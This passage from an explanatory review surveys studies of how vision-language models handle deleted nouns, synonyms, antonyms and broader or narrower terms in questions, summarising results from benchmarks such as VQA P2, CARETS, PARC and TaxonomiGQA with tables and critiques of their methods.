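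ViLT may not have learned the word "camise". Kim and colleagues trained its word representations from scratch, largely on short descriptions of pictures, instead of starting from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Words like "camise" and "felicitous" must be very rare in such descriptions. ViLT also splits many words into fragments before processing them, and even "giraffe" becomes "gi", "raf" and "fe". A changed answer after such a rare word is substituted is therefore weak evidence about how well the model understands clothing or happiness. An unchanged answer can be just as uninformative. ViLT answered "yes" both when asked whether the animals were eating and when asked about the "acrodont", and Stoikou and colleagues take this as proper understanding of a narrower term. A model that ignored the unknown word would probably have given the same answer.

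For the hydrant, Stoikou and colleagues would have preferred a more uncertain answer, such as "nothing". Taken literally, "nothing" would mean that the picture shows a navy hydrant with nothing around it. If there is only one hydrant, "posts" is more helpful. ViLT had no good way to reject a question, and an older experiment suggests that this matters. VizWiz is a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, with "unanswerable" as one of the possible answers. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) reports that a model called Pythia, which had learned to use this answer, rejected more than 90% of questions about absent objects, such as "which country's flag is this?". The high rate may partly reflect a general readiness to say "unanswerable", but it shows that a model of ViLT's era could reject questions if it was trained with that option.

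### Deleting a noun

Stoikou and colleagues wanted accuracy to fall after only one type of change, deletion. On VQAv2, deletion lowered ViLT's accuracy from 76.9% to 59.1%, so the model kept 77% of its original accuracy. On Visual Genome it kept 68%. Nobody measured how many of the shortened questions a person could still answer, so it is unclear whether ViLT kept too much of its accuracy.

The examples suggest that many questions remained answerable after a word was deleted. Without "woman's", the question "Is the woman's hair tied back?" still makes sense, and ViLT's answer stayed "no". ViLT also tended to keep its answer when words such as "image", "photographs", "man" or "room" were deleted, which often add little to a question about a picture. Other deletions left only a fragment. When "What color is the bathroom?" lost its last word, ViLT's answer changed from yellow to white. Stoikou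 and colleagues observe that in such cases ViLT tends to name the dominant colour in the picture, which they consider justified because a person would probably do the same.

Deleting a noun lowered ViLT's accuracy on VQAv2 by 17.8 points, while replacing it with a sibling lowered it by 22.9 points. The original accuracy was the same in both cases. This difference makes sense if ViLT answers about the most prominent thing in the picture when a noun is missing, since the question was often about that thing. A sibling directs the model to something else, so even a correct answer to the new question is marked wrong under the original answer key.

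### Earlier experiments with shortened questions

Researchers were removing words from VQA questions long before ViLT. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) describes hiding parts of the question or the image and measuring how much a model's answer probabilities change.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, gave three models the beginning of each question and added words from left to right. After half the question, the models had already reached their final answer in 40%, 49% and 45% of cases. This is not always a mistake. For the question "What type of surface is the man standing on?", one model reached the right answer, "grass", at "What type of surface". The remaining words were unnecessary for this picture, though they might have mattered for a different one.

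Agrawal and colleagues also removed all words of one part of speech at a time. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" affected the answers most, and removing pronouns affected them least. But the results varied with the kind of question. The models were most sensitive to adjectives in yes/no questions, and to nouns in questions that called for neither a number nor "yes" or "no". An average over all questions, such as ViLT's 59.1%, does not show these differences.

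In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened questions by repeatedly removing a word that contributed little to a model's confidence in its answer, stopping when any further removal would have changed the answer. On average, only 2.3 words remained. For example, "What color is the flower?" was cut to "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow" with almost the same confidence (82.7% before and 81.9% after).

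Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, some in full and some shortened. People were right on 76.1% of the full questions but only 40.6% of the shortened ones, while the model, by design, kept all its correct answers. This is much stronger evidence of a fault than ViLT's deletion result, because the human scores show that the shortened questions no longer contained enough information. But Feng and colleagues deliberately looked for words the model could do without, so their result shows how little of a question can be enough for a model, not how removing a random noun affects its answers.

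In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested the same network as Feng and colleagues and found that it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when given an empty question. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, it kept more than half of its original accuracy. They suspect that the network uses generic words like "color", "many" and "is" to determine the type of answer, then selects from a few answers of that type that suit the picture. In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The network still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

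Expressed as shares of the original accuracy, the results look like this:

| Test | What remained of the question | Original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stoikou and colleagues, VQAv2 | All but one noun | 77% |
| Stoikou and colleagues, Visual Genome | All but one noun | 68% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, three models | First half | 67% to 74% |
| Mudrakarta and colleagues | Only "color", where it occurred | More than 50% |
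| Mudrakarta and colleagues | Nothing | 44% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, one model | Nothing | 44% |

The models and datasets differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But the bottom two rows, which agree closely despite coming from different networks, show that the natural baseline for a shortened question is well above zero. Running ViLT with empty questions would have shown how much of the 59.1% came from the picture and common answers, and how much from the remaining words.

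### Removing words from questions to current models

Two recent benchmarks include such a run. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, tests the model with the picture but without the question. For multiple-choice items the model still gets the options, and for yes/no items the picture comes with only the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses a similar condition for multiple-choice questions, and another in which the model gets only the options.

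*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test closer to random deletion. The researchers altered questions by randomly dropping words, shuffling phrases, adding typing errors, or having a language model make the question vague or subjective. They put the altered questions to four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 12B. They measured uncertainty instead of accuracy, mostly by sampling ten answers to each question and checking how much they differed. If a model detects a missing word, it should become less certain. Uncertainty rose by more than the noise between repeated samples in 61 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, change and measure. That figure combines dropped words with the other text changes, and nobody checked how many of the altered questions had become unclear. When they counted errors, Wang and colleagues left out changes to the question that could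 alter the right answer, which avoids the main problem with the ViLT scores.

*SurgCheck* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images of surgery, avoids this problem differently, by removing only words that do not affect the right answer. Some altered versions replace an instrument's name with "tool", and others omit a reference to a hand. The picture stays the same, and the old answer key remains valid. These small changes caused substantial drops in accuracy, which suggests that the models had been using the removed words as clues. After additional training on surgical questions, one model, LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B, could take similar shortcuts even without the picture when the original questions asked about an action or its target, but not when they required spatial understanding.

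None of these tests repeats the ViLT experiment on a current model by deleting one random noun and measuring accuracy. Such a test would need human answers to the shortened questions and would have to let the model ask what is missing. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) studies the information people leave out of real questions. Its instructions for rewriting those questions call for a visible placeholder wherever the missing detail cannot be inferred. Similarly, asking for the missing noun would be a better response to "Where are the?" than ViLT's answer, "table".

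## Do models treat synonyms alike and antonyms as opposites?

The ViLT test contains faulty substitutions, which make it hard to tell how a model handles true synonyms, and its results include no antonyms. VQA P2, which Whitehead and colleagues built three years earlier, covers both. Some of its altered questions replace a single word with a synonym, such as "refrigerator" with "fridge". Others replace a phrase with a paraphrase, such as "participating in" with "taking part in", or use an antonym to reverse the question. Its rules exclude unfamiliar words and doubtful paraphrases, and limit antonyms to simple yes/no questions.

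They tested four models of the time. BAN, which uses attention to link words to regions of the picture, was the best single model on VQAv2 among those that used no outside data. The Transformer had the same architecture as LXMERT, an early vision-language model, but no large-scale pre-training. StackNMN and XNM are modular networks, which split a question into steps such as finding an object and describing it. All four were trained on VQAv2's training questions. The altered questions come from its validation set, so none of the models had trained on the originals. The table shows percent accuracy before and after each change, and the drop in percentage points.

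| Model | Synonyms | Paraphrases | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 66.3 → 64.5 (1.8) | 56.7 → 56.3 (0.4) | 86.0 → 73.9 (12.1) |
| Transformer | 64.2 → 61.0 (3.2) | 54.7 → 53.0 (1.7) | 84.2 → 73.0 (11.2) |
| StackNMN | 63.5 → 61.2 (2.3) | 53.6 → 53.2 (0.4) | 84.9 → 74.8 (10.1) |
| XNM | 65.2 → 62.8 (2.4) | 56.8 → 55.6 (1.2) | 85.1 → 74.3 (10.8) |

Paraphrases hurt the models' performance least, but this doesn't show that the models understood them best. Whitehead and colleagues point out that paraphrases tend to change linking phrases such as "be considered", which a model can ignore and still answer correctly. Synonyms more often replace the name of the thing the question is about.

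Accuracy fell most on antonyms, but the models did react to most of them. BAN scored 73.9% on the altered questions. If it had ignored the antonyms and repeated its original answers, it would have scored about 14%, because the 86% it had answered correctly would all have become wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key, which reverses the answer even for pairs such as "full" and "empty", where "no" can be right for both. The modular networks scored less than two points higher than the other two models on the altered antonym questions, and Whitehead and colleagues trained every model with the same single random seed.

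### Training a model on altered questions

Whitehead and colleagues also tried to make modular networks more consistent, with a training method called Q3R. "Are the buildings tall?" and "Are the buildings short?" have opposite answers, but a model can reach both by finding the buildings and judging their height. Q3R therefore rewards the model for using the same steps, whatever the answers are.

At each step *t*, a modular network gives every module a weight that determines how much the module contributes. Let *w*ₜ be the weights for the original question and *w̃*ₜ those for the altered one. Q3R adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

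L = λ · Σₜ d(wₜ, w̃ₜ)

Here *d* measures the difference between the two sets of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies in about a fifth of the training steps and is zero if the model uses the same modules to the same degree for both questions.

With Q3R, XNM's consensus score on VQA P2 rose from 68.8% to 74.4%, and its accuracy on the altered questions rose from 64.7% to 68.1%. The consensus scores of two other modular networks each rose by about six points. XNM's consensus score rose most on antonyms (76.0% to 84.7%), less on synonyms (67.6% to 72.9%) and hardly at all on paraphrases (60.7% to 61.8%). Accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions barely changed.

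However, the same substitution rules produced both the test and the training pairs, so the model had already seen swaps such as "open" for "closed", even though the photographs and questions were new to it. On VQA-Rephrasings, for which people rewrote the questions freely, Q3R raised XNM's consensus score by only 0.4 points and its accuracy on the rewritten questions by 0.7. Most of the gain on VQA P2 therefore probably comes from practice with these particular substitutions.

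### Why did ViLT lose more on synonyms?

On VQAv2, ViLT lost 12.7 points when a synonym replaced a verb, and more when a synonym replaced an adjective. Even the 12.7-point loss is about four times the largest synonym drop in VQA P2.

Filters could explain much of the gap. The vocabulary filter in VQA P2 excludes words that did not appear in the models' training data, whereas the ViLT test included "felicitous". The confidence filter removes doubtful pairs, and the synonym rules that Whitehead and colleagues give as examples, such as "car" to "automobile" and "phone" to "telephone", are unlikely to introduce a wrong sense. Whitehead and colleagues checked word senses only for antonyms, so synonyms were protected only indirectly, but the ViLT test apparently had no protection against wrong senses.

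Faulty words in 29% of the questions would be enough to produce ViLT's whole 12.7-point loss. This rough estimate assumes that ViLT lost 2.4 points on sound questions, the average loss for synonyms in VQA P2, and that a faulty word halved its accuracy, from 76.8% to 38.4%. Nobody has counted the faulty questions, but 29% would not be surprising for a program that apparently ignores word senses, given how often the attack PWWS chose a synonym in the wrong sense.

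The comparison is still inconclusive because the two tests differ in other ways too. ViLT is a different kind of model from the four in VQA P2, and it had probably seen the original questions in training. Stoikou and colleagues replaced verbs and adjectives with synonyms, while the example rules for VQA P2 all involve nouns. The two teams also used different criteria for matching answers. Running ViLT on the synonym questions of VQA P2 would separate the effect of the model from that of the questions.

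### Rewordings in newer models

Accuracy also fell slightly on average in a recent test with freer rewording. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) had a language model reword 659 questions about whether two things in a photograph have the same colour or material. They kept only versions that named the same two things and passed a check that the answer had not changed. The mean accuracy of eight open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fell from 67.8% to 64.8%. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of them, lost 9.2 points, while Qwen3.5, one of the newest, lost 0.3.

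An average can stay stable even when many answers change. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports how often models changed their answers about two types of MRI scan after a lexical rephrasing. The rates were 8.9% and 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.0% and 12.5% for GPT-5.4, and 14.8% and 10.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The differences between the models mean little because the percentages imply only 80 to 90 cases per test, so a rate of 12% is about ten changed answers. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the question without rephrasing it.

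### Opposites in newer models

VQA P2 and CARETS test antonyms with yes/no questions about a single picture. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares two pictures instead, with questions such as "Which animal has longer fur?", answered "left" or "right". When "shorter" replaces "longer", the answer should switch sides. This avoids the problem of contrary terms, because one animal must have shorter fur than the other unless they are equal. A language model wrote the antonyms and the researchers checked them by hand.

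They tested 22 models on seven datasets and adjusted self-consistency for guessing. If *s* is the share of pairs on which the answers relate as they should, and *r* is the share expected from random answers, the adjusted score for a model that does better than chance is

(s − r) / (1 − r)

A perfect model scores 1 and a model that guesses scores 0. The averages over all models and datasets were as follows:

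| Change to the question | Should the answer change? | Adjusted self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Turned into an instruction | No | 0.78 |
| Made more concise | No | 0.73 |
| Made wordier | No | 0.63 |
| "Not" added | Yes | 0.35 |
| "More" changed to "less" | Yes | 0.24 |
| Antonym substituted | Yes | 0.09 |

The antonym average of 0.09 combines very different results. A score of 0 means that the models switched answers in 50% of the pairs, as they would by guessing randomly between two answers. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, the score was 0.48, so they switched in 74%. On NYU-Depth, a dataset of indoor scenes, it was −0.34, so they switched in only 33%.

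These models date from 2024 or earlier. Wu and Latecki tested some newer ones by asking two questions about each pair of things, one using the word "same" and the other "different". The correct answer to exactly one of the questions is "yes", so a model that gives both the same answer contradicts itself. Otherwise, it gets both right or both wrong. The first two columns of figures show the published percentages for 670 questions, and the last column shows the remaining percentage.

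| Model | Contradictory answers | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 91.6 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 39.4 | 46.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.2 | 69.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.0 | 59.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.7 | 76.7 | 17.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | 22.4 | 61.3 | 16.3 |
| InternVL3 | 23.7 | 63.0 | 13.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 32.3 |

The models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of the questions on average. Without LLaVA-1.5, which nearly always gave the same answer to both versions, the average is 22.8%. Most of the newer models therefore treat "same" and "different" as opposites about three times out of four.

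Qwen3.5's low rate of contradictions, which makes it look far better than the other models, is misleading because the model tends to judge that two things differ, however the question is put. With GQA's original wording, it correctly answered 97.0% of the questions about pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those about pairs that matched. It evidently understands that the two words are opposites. But about three quarters of the pairs differ, so a model that ignored the picture and always judged the two things to be different would never contradict itself and would answer both questions correctly about 75% of the time, almost as often as Qwen3.5.

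### Why do models contradict themselves?

Poor visual perception explains few of these errors. InternVL3 wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a frisbee and a dress differed in colour, but when asked about each separately, it described the frisbee as white and the dress as red. Wu and Latecki found that, across the eight models, comparing the two separate descriptions gave the right result for 66.3% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly. Enlarged crops of the two objects raised accuracy only from 68.2% to 69.3%.

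The models followed their own descriptions much more reliably when they could not see the picture. Given only their two descriptions and the question, seven of them followed the descriptions 99.7% of the time. When they could still see the picture, they followed a description that disagreed with their first answer 78.7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 was the exception and could not reliably compare two values even in text. When Wu and Latecki got the answer by comparing the descriptions wherever the model gave both, contradictions between "same" and "different" fell from 31.4% to 3.4%.

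An auditor who finds a contradiction can use this procedure. If the model describes the objects correctly separately but answers the direct question wrongly, it has recognised the objects, and the error comes from how it compares them or handles the question.

### "Bigger" and "smaller", "left" and "right"

Comparisons of size produced an even weaker result. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. The pictures come from Visual CounterFact, a dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), and some reverse the usual sizes of two objects, so that a fly might be larger than a strawberry. When the researchers changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement with the original result fell to between 48% and 54%. In a separate check with three models,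 results from seven rewordings of a colour question agreed with the original result 93.9% of the time.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match keywords instead of comparing sizes. That is possible, but a model that ignored the changed word would name the same object both times. Agreement would be close to 0% or 100%, depending on how one counts it, and not close to 50%. The paper doesn't specify how agreement was counted once the right answer had changed, or which models and how many pictures the figure covers. The pictures are also deliberately misleading, so the result may not apply to ordinary photographs.

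The word "smaller" is probably not the obstacle in itself, at least for larger models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports a test of language models on text-only questions, such as which of two cities is larger. Accuracy tended to drop when "smaller" replaced "larger", but the gap shrank as models grew and was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

Models also have trouble with spatial opposites. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that generate text rarely changed their yes/no judgement when "left" was replaced with "right". It also describes their rates of change as statistically indistinguishable from chance for many relations, which is consistent with rare changes only if the samples were small or the chance rate was low. An unchanged "no" can be correct, because "left" and "right" are also contrary terms. A cup directly above a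 plate, for example, is neither to its left nor to its right.

### Image-text encoders

Image-text encoders, such as CLIP, responded to the change more often in the left/right test. These models don't answer questions but turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and score how well they match. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) tested nine of these encoders on 40,000 photographs, each with five human captions.

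A good encoder should score a caption and its paraphrase nearly the same, and score a caption with a false word lower. Lee's paraphrases include added phrases such as "a photo of", passive constructions, and synonyms from a hand-made table. To make the false captions, a program used lists of 11 objects, 11 colours and 5 numbers, and replaced a listed word in the caption with another from the same list. This resembles sibling substitution without the hierarchy, so "dog" may become "truck" as easily as "cat". The table gives the results for five of the encoders.

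| Encoder | Average change in score after a paraphrase | Average fall in score after a false word | Original caption scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP base (224 pixels) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

For the first three encoders, a false word had three to six times the effect of a paraphrase. Results were weakest for numbers. A false number lowered CLIP's score for a caption by only 0.004 on average, half as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. CLIP scored the original caption higher than the false one 66.5% of the time for numbers, compared with 82.7% for colours and 95.5% for objects.

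The SigLIP results may come from a fault in the set-up, which is worth ruling out. SigLIP classifies photographs well by comparing them with short descriptions, and an encoder could hardly do that if it ranked "dog" above "cat" no more often than chance for a picture of a dog. Lee attributes the results to training, because SigLIP learns to score each picture-caption pair separately, while CLIP learns to rank captions against one another.

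The program also never checks the picture, so a supposedly false caption may be true of a photograph that shows both a dog and a cat. Since the encoders only produce scores, the results don't show how a model that answers questions would respond to the same words.

### Synonyms and directions in robot instructions

Some vision-language models control robots, turning camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions for two of these models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. A language model proposed synonyms and broader terms, which the researchers verified against WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They also reversed directions such as "left" and "right", replaced nouns with the names of absent objects, and removed the instruction.

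Wulff and Cangelosi used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks. For each moment, they estimated how much the error in the predicted movement would change if they restored one layer's internal activity to what it had been under the original instruction. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models, and synonyms had a much smaller one.

In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym or a broader term. The small reaction to synonyms may therefore mean that the model makes little use of nouns in these tasks, rather than that it recognizes synonyms as equivalent. The instructions are short and the scenes simple, so the picture may be enough to show what the robot has to do. A test of synonyms needs a comparison with words that change the meaning.

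Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even after reversing a direction, so they could show that a word affected the movement but not that the new movement was right. Their fast estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with a more exact method for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs.

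Models appear to treat synonyms less alike in tests where the robot carries out the whole task. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that changing "plate" to "dish" lowered task success by 56 percentage points for π0.5 and by 19 points for its predecessor, π0. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. These are not typical cases, because the researchers were searching for wordings that made a difference. But they also found that 44% of candidate pairs of wordings produced a statistically significant difference of at least 18 points in π0.5 on tasks from the model's final training, compared with 5% on other tasks. They suspect that the model had memorised the phrasing used in that training.

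A small effect on each predicted movement can still ruin a task, because a robot makes many movements in a row and each one starts where the last one ended. In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) scored object choice and task completion separately. The instructions used a landmark to identify the right bowl, and the researchers replaced the word for that landmark with synonyms that were not in the robot's training instructions. The robot still went to the right bowl with synonyms, though not with made-up words. However, in one task it completed only 67.6% of its attempts with synonyms, compared with 100% with the original word. Further training with a variety of landmark words fixed this, even for synonyms not included in that training, but further training on the original instructions did not.

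## Do models follow a noun to broader and narrower terms?

Unlike replacing a noun with a synonym, replacing it with a broader term is certain to preserve only a "yes" answer, and replacing it with a narrower term only a "no", so a test of these relations must start from questions with known answers. Jimenez and colleagues took this approach in 2022 when they built CARETS. They filled nearly 200 question templates with objects and attributes from GQA's scene graphs, and took the broader terms (hypernyms) from their hand-checked version of WordNet's hierarchy. Their test of broader and narrower terms pairs each of 13,952 questions about whether something is in the picture with an altered version.

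They tested six models of the time, all trained on GQA. LXMERT, ViLBERT and VisualBERT had also been trained on large sets of pictures paired with text. MMBT started from a language model, BAN from pre-trained image features only, and CNN+LSTM almost from scratch. The human figures are based on majority votes on a sample of the questions. The table gives percentages, with the change in accuracy in percentage points, and lists the model whose accuracy fell most first.

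| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Change in accuracy | Self-consistency, hypernym pairs | Self-consistency, hyponym pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBT | 82 | 66 | −16 | 61 | 80 |
| ViLBERT | 85 | 72 | −13 | 69 | 84 |
| VisualBERT | 81 | 69 | −12 | 68 | 80 |
| LXMERT | 89 | 82 | −7 | 80 | 87 |
| BAN | 79 | 76 | −3 | 75 | 79 |
| CNN+LSTM | 49 | 56 | +7 | 75 | 72 |
| Humans | 96 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 96 |

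Jimenez and colleagues conclude that models handle a move to a narrower term better than a move to a broader one. The last two columns do not quite support this, because every pair contains one broad and one narrow question, and self-consistency is the same whichever counts as the original. The columns differ instead in the right answer, which is "yes" in every hypernym pair and "no" in every hyponym pair. So most models were less consistent about things that were in the picture than about things that were not. A tendency to answer "no" could produce the same gap even in a model that had no special trouble with broad terms.

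The accuracy columns are better evidence. Both questions in a pair have the same answer, so the original and altered sets contain the same mix of "yes" and "no". A general tendency to say "no" should therefore lower both scores about equally. Yet ViLBERT's accuracy fell by 13 points and MMBT's by 16, while people's did not fall. The most likely reason, suggested by Jimenez and colleagues, is that a model can detect a steak and still answer "no" when asked about meat.

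The models did worse on the tests where the answer should change. Self-consistency ranged from 10.5% to 71.1% for antonyms and from 18% to 28% for added negation, while people scored about 89% on both.

Jimenez and colleagues also retrained LXMERT with 95,000 extra questions generated from the CARETS templates and GQA's training images. Its comprehensive accuracy on broader and narrower terms rose by 14.9 points to 92.4%, and its self-consistency reached 94.0%, matching the human figure. Accuracy on ordinary GQA questions stayed near 70.6%. The experiment shows that a model of this kind can learn to answer such questions, but the training and test questions shared their templates and probably most of their nouns. The result therefore does not show whether LXMERT would also follow a noun that was not in the extra questions.

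### Few nouns survive the checks

Qin and colleagues built TaxonomiGQA to find out whether training on images changes what a language model knows about categories. They compared vision-language models with the text-only language models they were built on. Each question comes with a written description of the scene instead of the picture, so that both kinds of model can answer it. If the description mentions a dog, the questions can ask about dogs, canines, mammals, vertebrates and animals. To get credit for any of these, a model must also reject four unrelated nouns, such as "fruit".

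The checks that made the expected answers reliable also removed most of the vocabulary. Qin and colleagues started with the nouns in GQA's questions, each at the bottom of its own chain of broader terms (hypernyms).

| Step | Chains left |
|---|---|
| All nouns in GQA's questions | 1,216 |
| Remove odd classifications and nouns with overly abstract hypernyms | 901 |
| Keep only suitable scenes and yes/no questions about a single object | 314 |
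| Drop question types in which an absent object would create a false premise | 126 |

Only about one noun in ten remained, and the last step also removed 19 of the 32 question types. The other 13 are all about whether something exists, sometimes with a property, as in "Are there any boats that are white?" The test therefore doesn't measure how a model handles broader terms in questions about colour, number or position. With these restrictions, the expected answers follow from the description.

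The final set has 148,020 questions, built from 276 pairs of a narrower and a broader term.

### Knowing a category and using it

In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better than its text-only counterpart, although the test contained no pictures. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which did not do better than its base model, Vicuna.

Training on GQA probably doesn't explain the gains. The three models known to have trained on it all belong to the LLaVA family, which includes the exception, and the clearest gains were in Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, which had not trained on it. The models had not simply memorised the answers either. Without the description, they answered only 49% to 60% of the original questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Molmo's gain may also have come from learning to follow instructions, which its base model had not done. The Qwen2.5 comparison does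 not have this problem.

The vision-language models might contain more knowledge about categories, or they might use the same knowledge better. To test the first possibility, Qin and colleagues asked directly about all 276 pairs, with questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" Most vision-language models did about as well as their counterparts. The researchers also compared how the two kinds of model arrange concepts internally. The similarities between concepts in a vision-language model had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with those in its base model, and both matched WordNet's hierarchy only moderately (0.38 to 0.43). Training on images had apparently changed the knowledge itself very little.

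The evidence for better use comes only from the Qwen2.5 pair. Qin and colleagues measured how much closer the representation of "dog" in the description was to that of "mammal" in the question than to those of unrelated nouns. Greater closeness correlated with correct answers, and in most layers the correlation was stronger in the vision-language model. That model also separated questions with a true hypernym more clearly from questions with an unrelated noun. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational, and they chose this pair because its performance gap was especially large.

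They suggest that pictures help because members of some categories look alike. Horses resemble other equines, whereas fish do not look much like other vertebrates. Visual similarity predicted the vision-language model's accuracy on broader terms (coefficient 0.52, standard error 0.19), but did not clearly predict the text-only model's (coefficient 0.23, standard error 0.17). Given their standard errors, the two coefficients are too close to establish a difference between the models. The analysis also covered only questions on which the vision-language model had done better.

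Testing with a description also removes the difficulty of interpreting an image. Qwen2.5-VL answered 98% of the original questions correctly from the description but only 81% from the picture. Errors in GQA's annotations may explain some of that gap, but a model that follows "dog" to "mammal" in text could still fail to do so with a photograph.

### Every level from a picture

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested this with about a million four-choice questions on what a pictured thing is at each level of a hierarchy. An anemone fish, for example, is also a spiny-finned fish, a fish, a vertebrate and an animal. The wrong options are the three other terms from the same level that an image-text encoder rated most similar to the picture.

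The table gives the percentage of pictures for which a model chose the correct narrowest name, and the percentage for which it was right at every level. In a text-only version, the correct narrowest name replaced the picture. The two ImageNet hierarchies come from WordNet.

| Model and hierarchy | Narrowest name | Every level | Every level, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ImageNet artefacts | 85.2 | 16.5 | 35.1 |
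| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ImageNet animals | 80.0 | 56.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, birds | 65.5 | 43.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, iNaturalist animals | 41.3 | 19.4 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o, ImageNet artefacts | 86.1 | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o, ImageNet animals | 85.5 | 67.7 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o, birds | 87.3 | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o, iNaturalist animals | 63.8 | 43.0 | 96.9 |

Newer open models had the same difficulty. Qwen3-VL-32B named 77.9% of the ImageNet animals correctly at the narrowest level but was right at every level for 59.6%.

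Being right at every level is a strict standard. A model that was right 90% of the time at each of six levels, with independent errors, would get only 53% of complete paths right. Even so, a person who recognises an anemone fish would almost always call it a fish, but *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) also reports that models often name the species correctly and get a higher category wrong. In that study, including the narrowest classification in the prompt made the answers more consistent.

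The artefacts need a different explanation. When given the names in text, GPT-4o placed 98.8% of the birds correctly at every level but only 42.3% of the artefacts. A model that knows the orders and families of birds very likely also knows what kind of thing a household object is. The low score for artefacts is probably due to WordNet's categories, many of which people rarely use or would define differently.

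Tan and colleagues argue that the language model is the bottleneck in open vision-language models because it lacks knowledge of the hierarchies. Across the five hierarchies for which they report text-only results, models that did badly with pictures also did badly in text. But when they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model, the classifiers recovered the hierarchy of plants almost perfectly from the deeper layers, even when the input was only a plant's name. The classifiers learned from the correct labels, so they may have supplied some of this knowledge themselves. If the information was already in the model, though, the model failed to use it, which is close to what Qin and colleagues found.

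The two studies used questions of very different difficulty, which may explain why their findings about language models' knowledge seem to conflict. A model needs only a rough concept of cats to answer "no" to "Is a cat a vehicle?", but it needs to have learned the word "Passeriformes" to choose a blue jay's order from four similar options.

Further training helped mostly with the hierarchy the model was trained on. After Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about plants, the share of plant pictures it got right at every level rose from 17.7% to 29.3%. The gain for ImageNet animals was only 2.6 points. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports better results from a training objective that rewards consistency along the whole path, but the method assumes a complete and balanced hierarchy, and the paper tests it only on classification.

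Visual similarity may lead a model to depart from the hierarchy. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, grouped categories by how close together 13 image-text encoders place them. Groupings based on text matched human taxonomies better than groupings based on pictures, but picture representations were better for telling the categories apart. In one encoder, the grouping based on pictures alone put birds with deer. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that text-only models can also be inconsistent, in their case when judging the plausibility of events as a noun is replaced with a broader or narrower term.

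### Drawing a noun from WordNet

Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt, allow a similar test in the other direction. If a model understands "canine", its pictures of a canine should show dogs, wolves or foxes. *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy* (Baryshnikov and Ryabinin, 2023) tested five models this way, using every WordNet hypernym of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each model generated 32 pictures per term, and an image classifier estimated which ImageNet category each picture showed.

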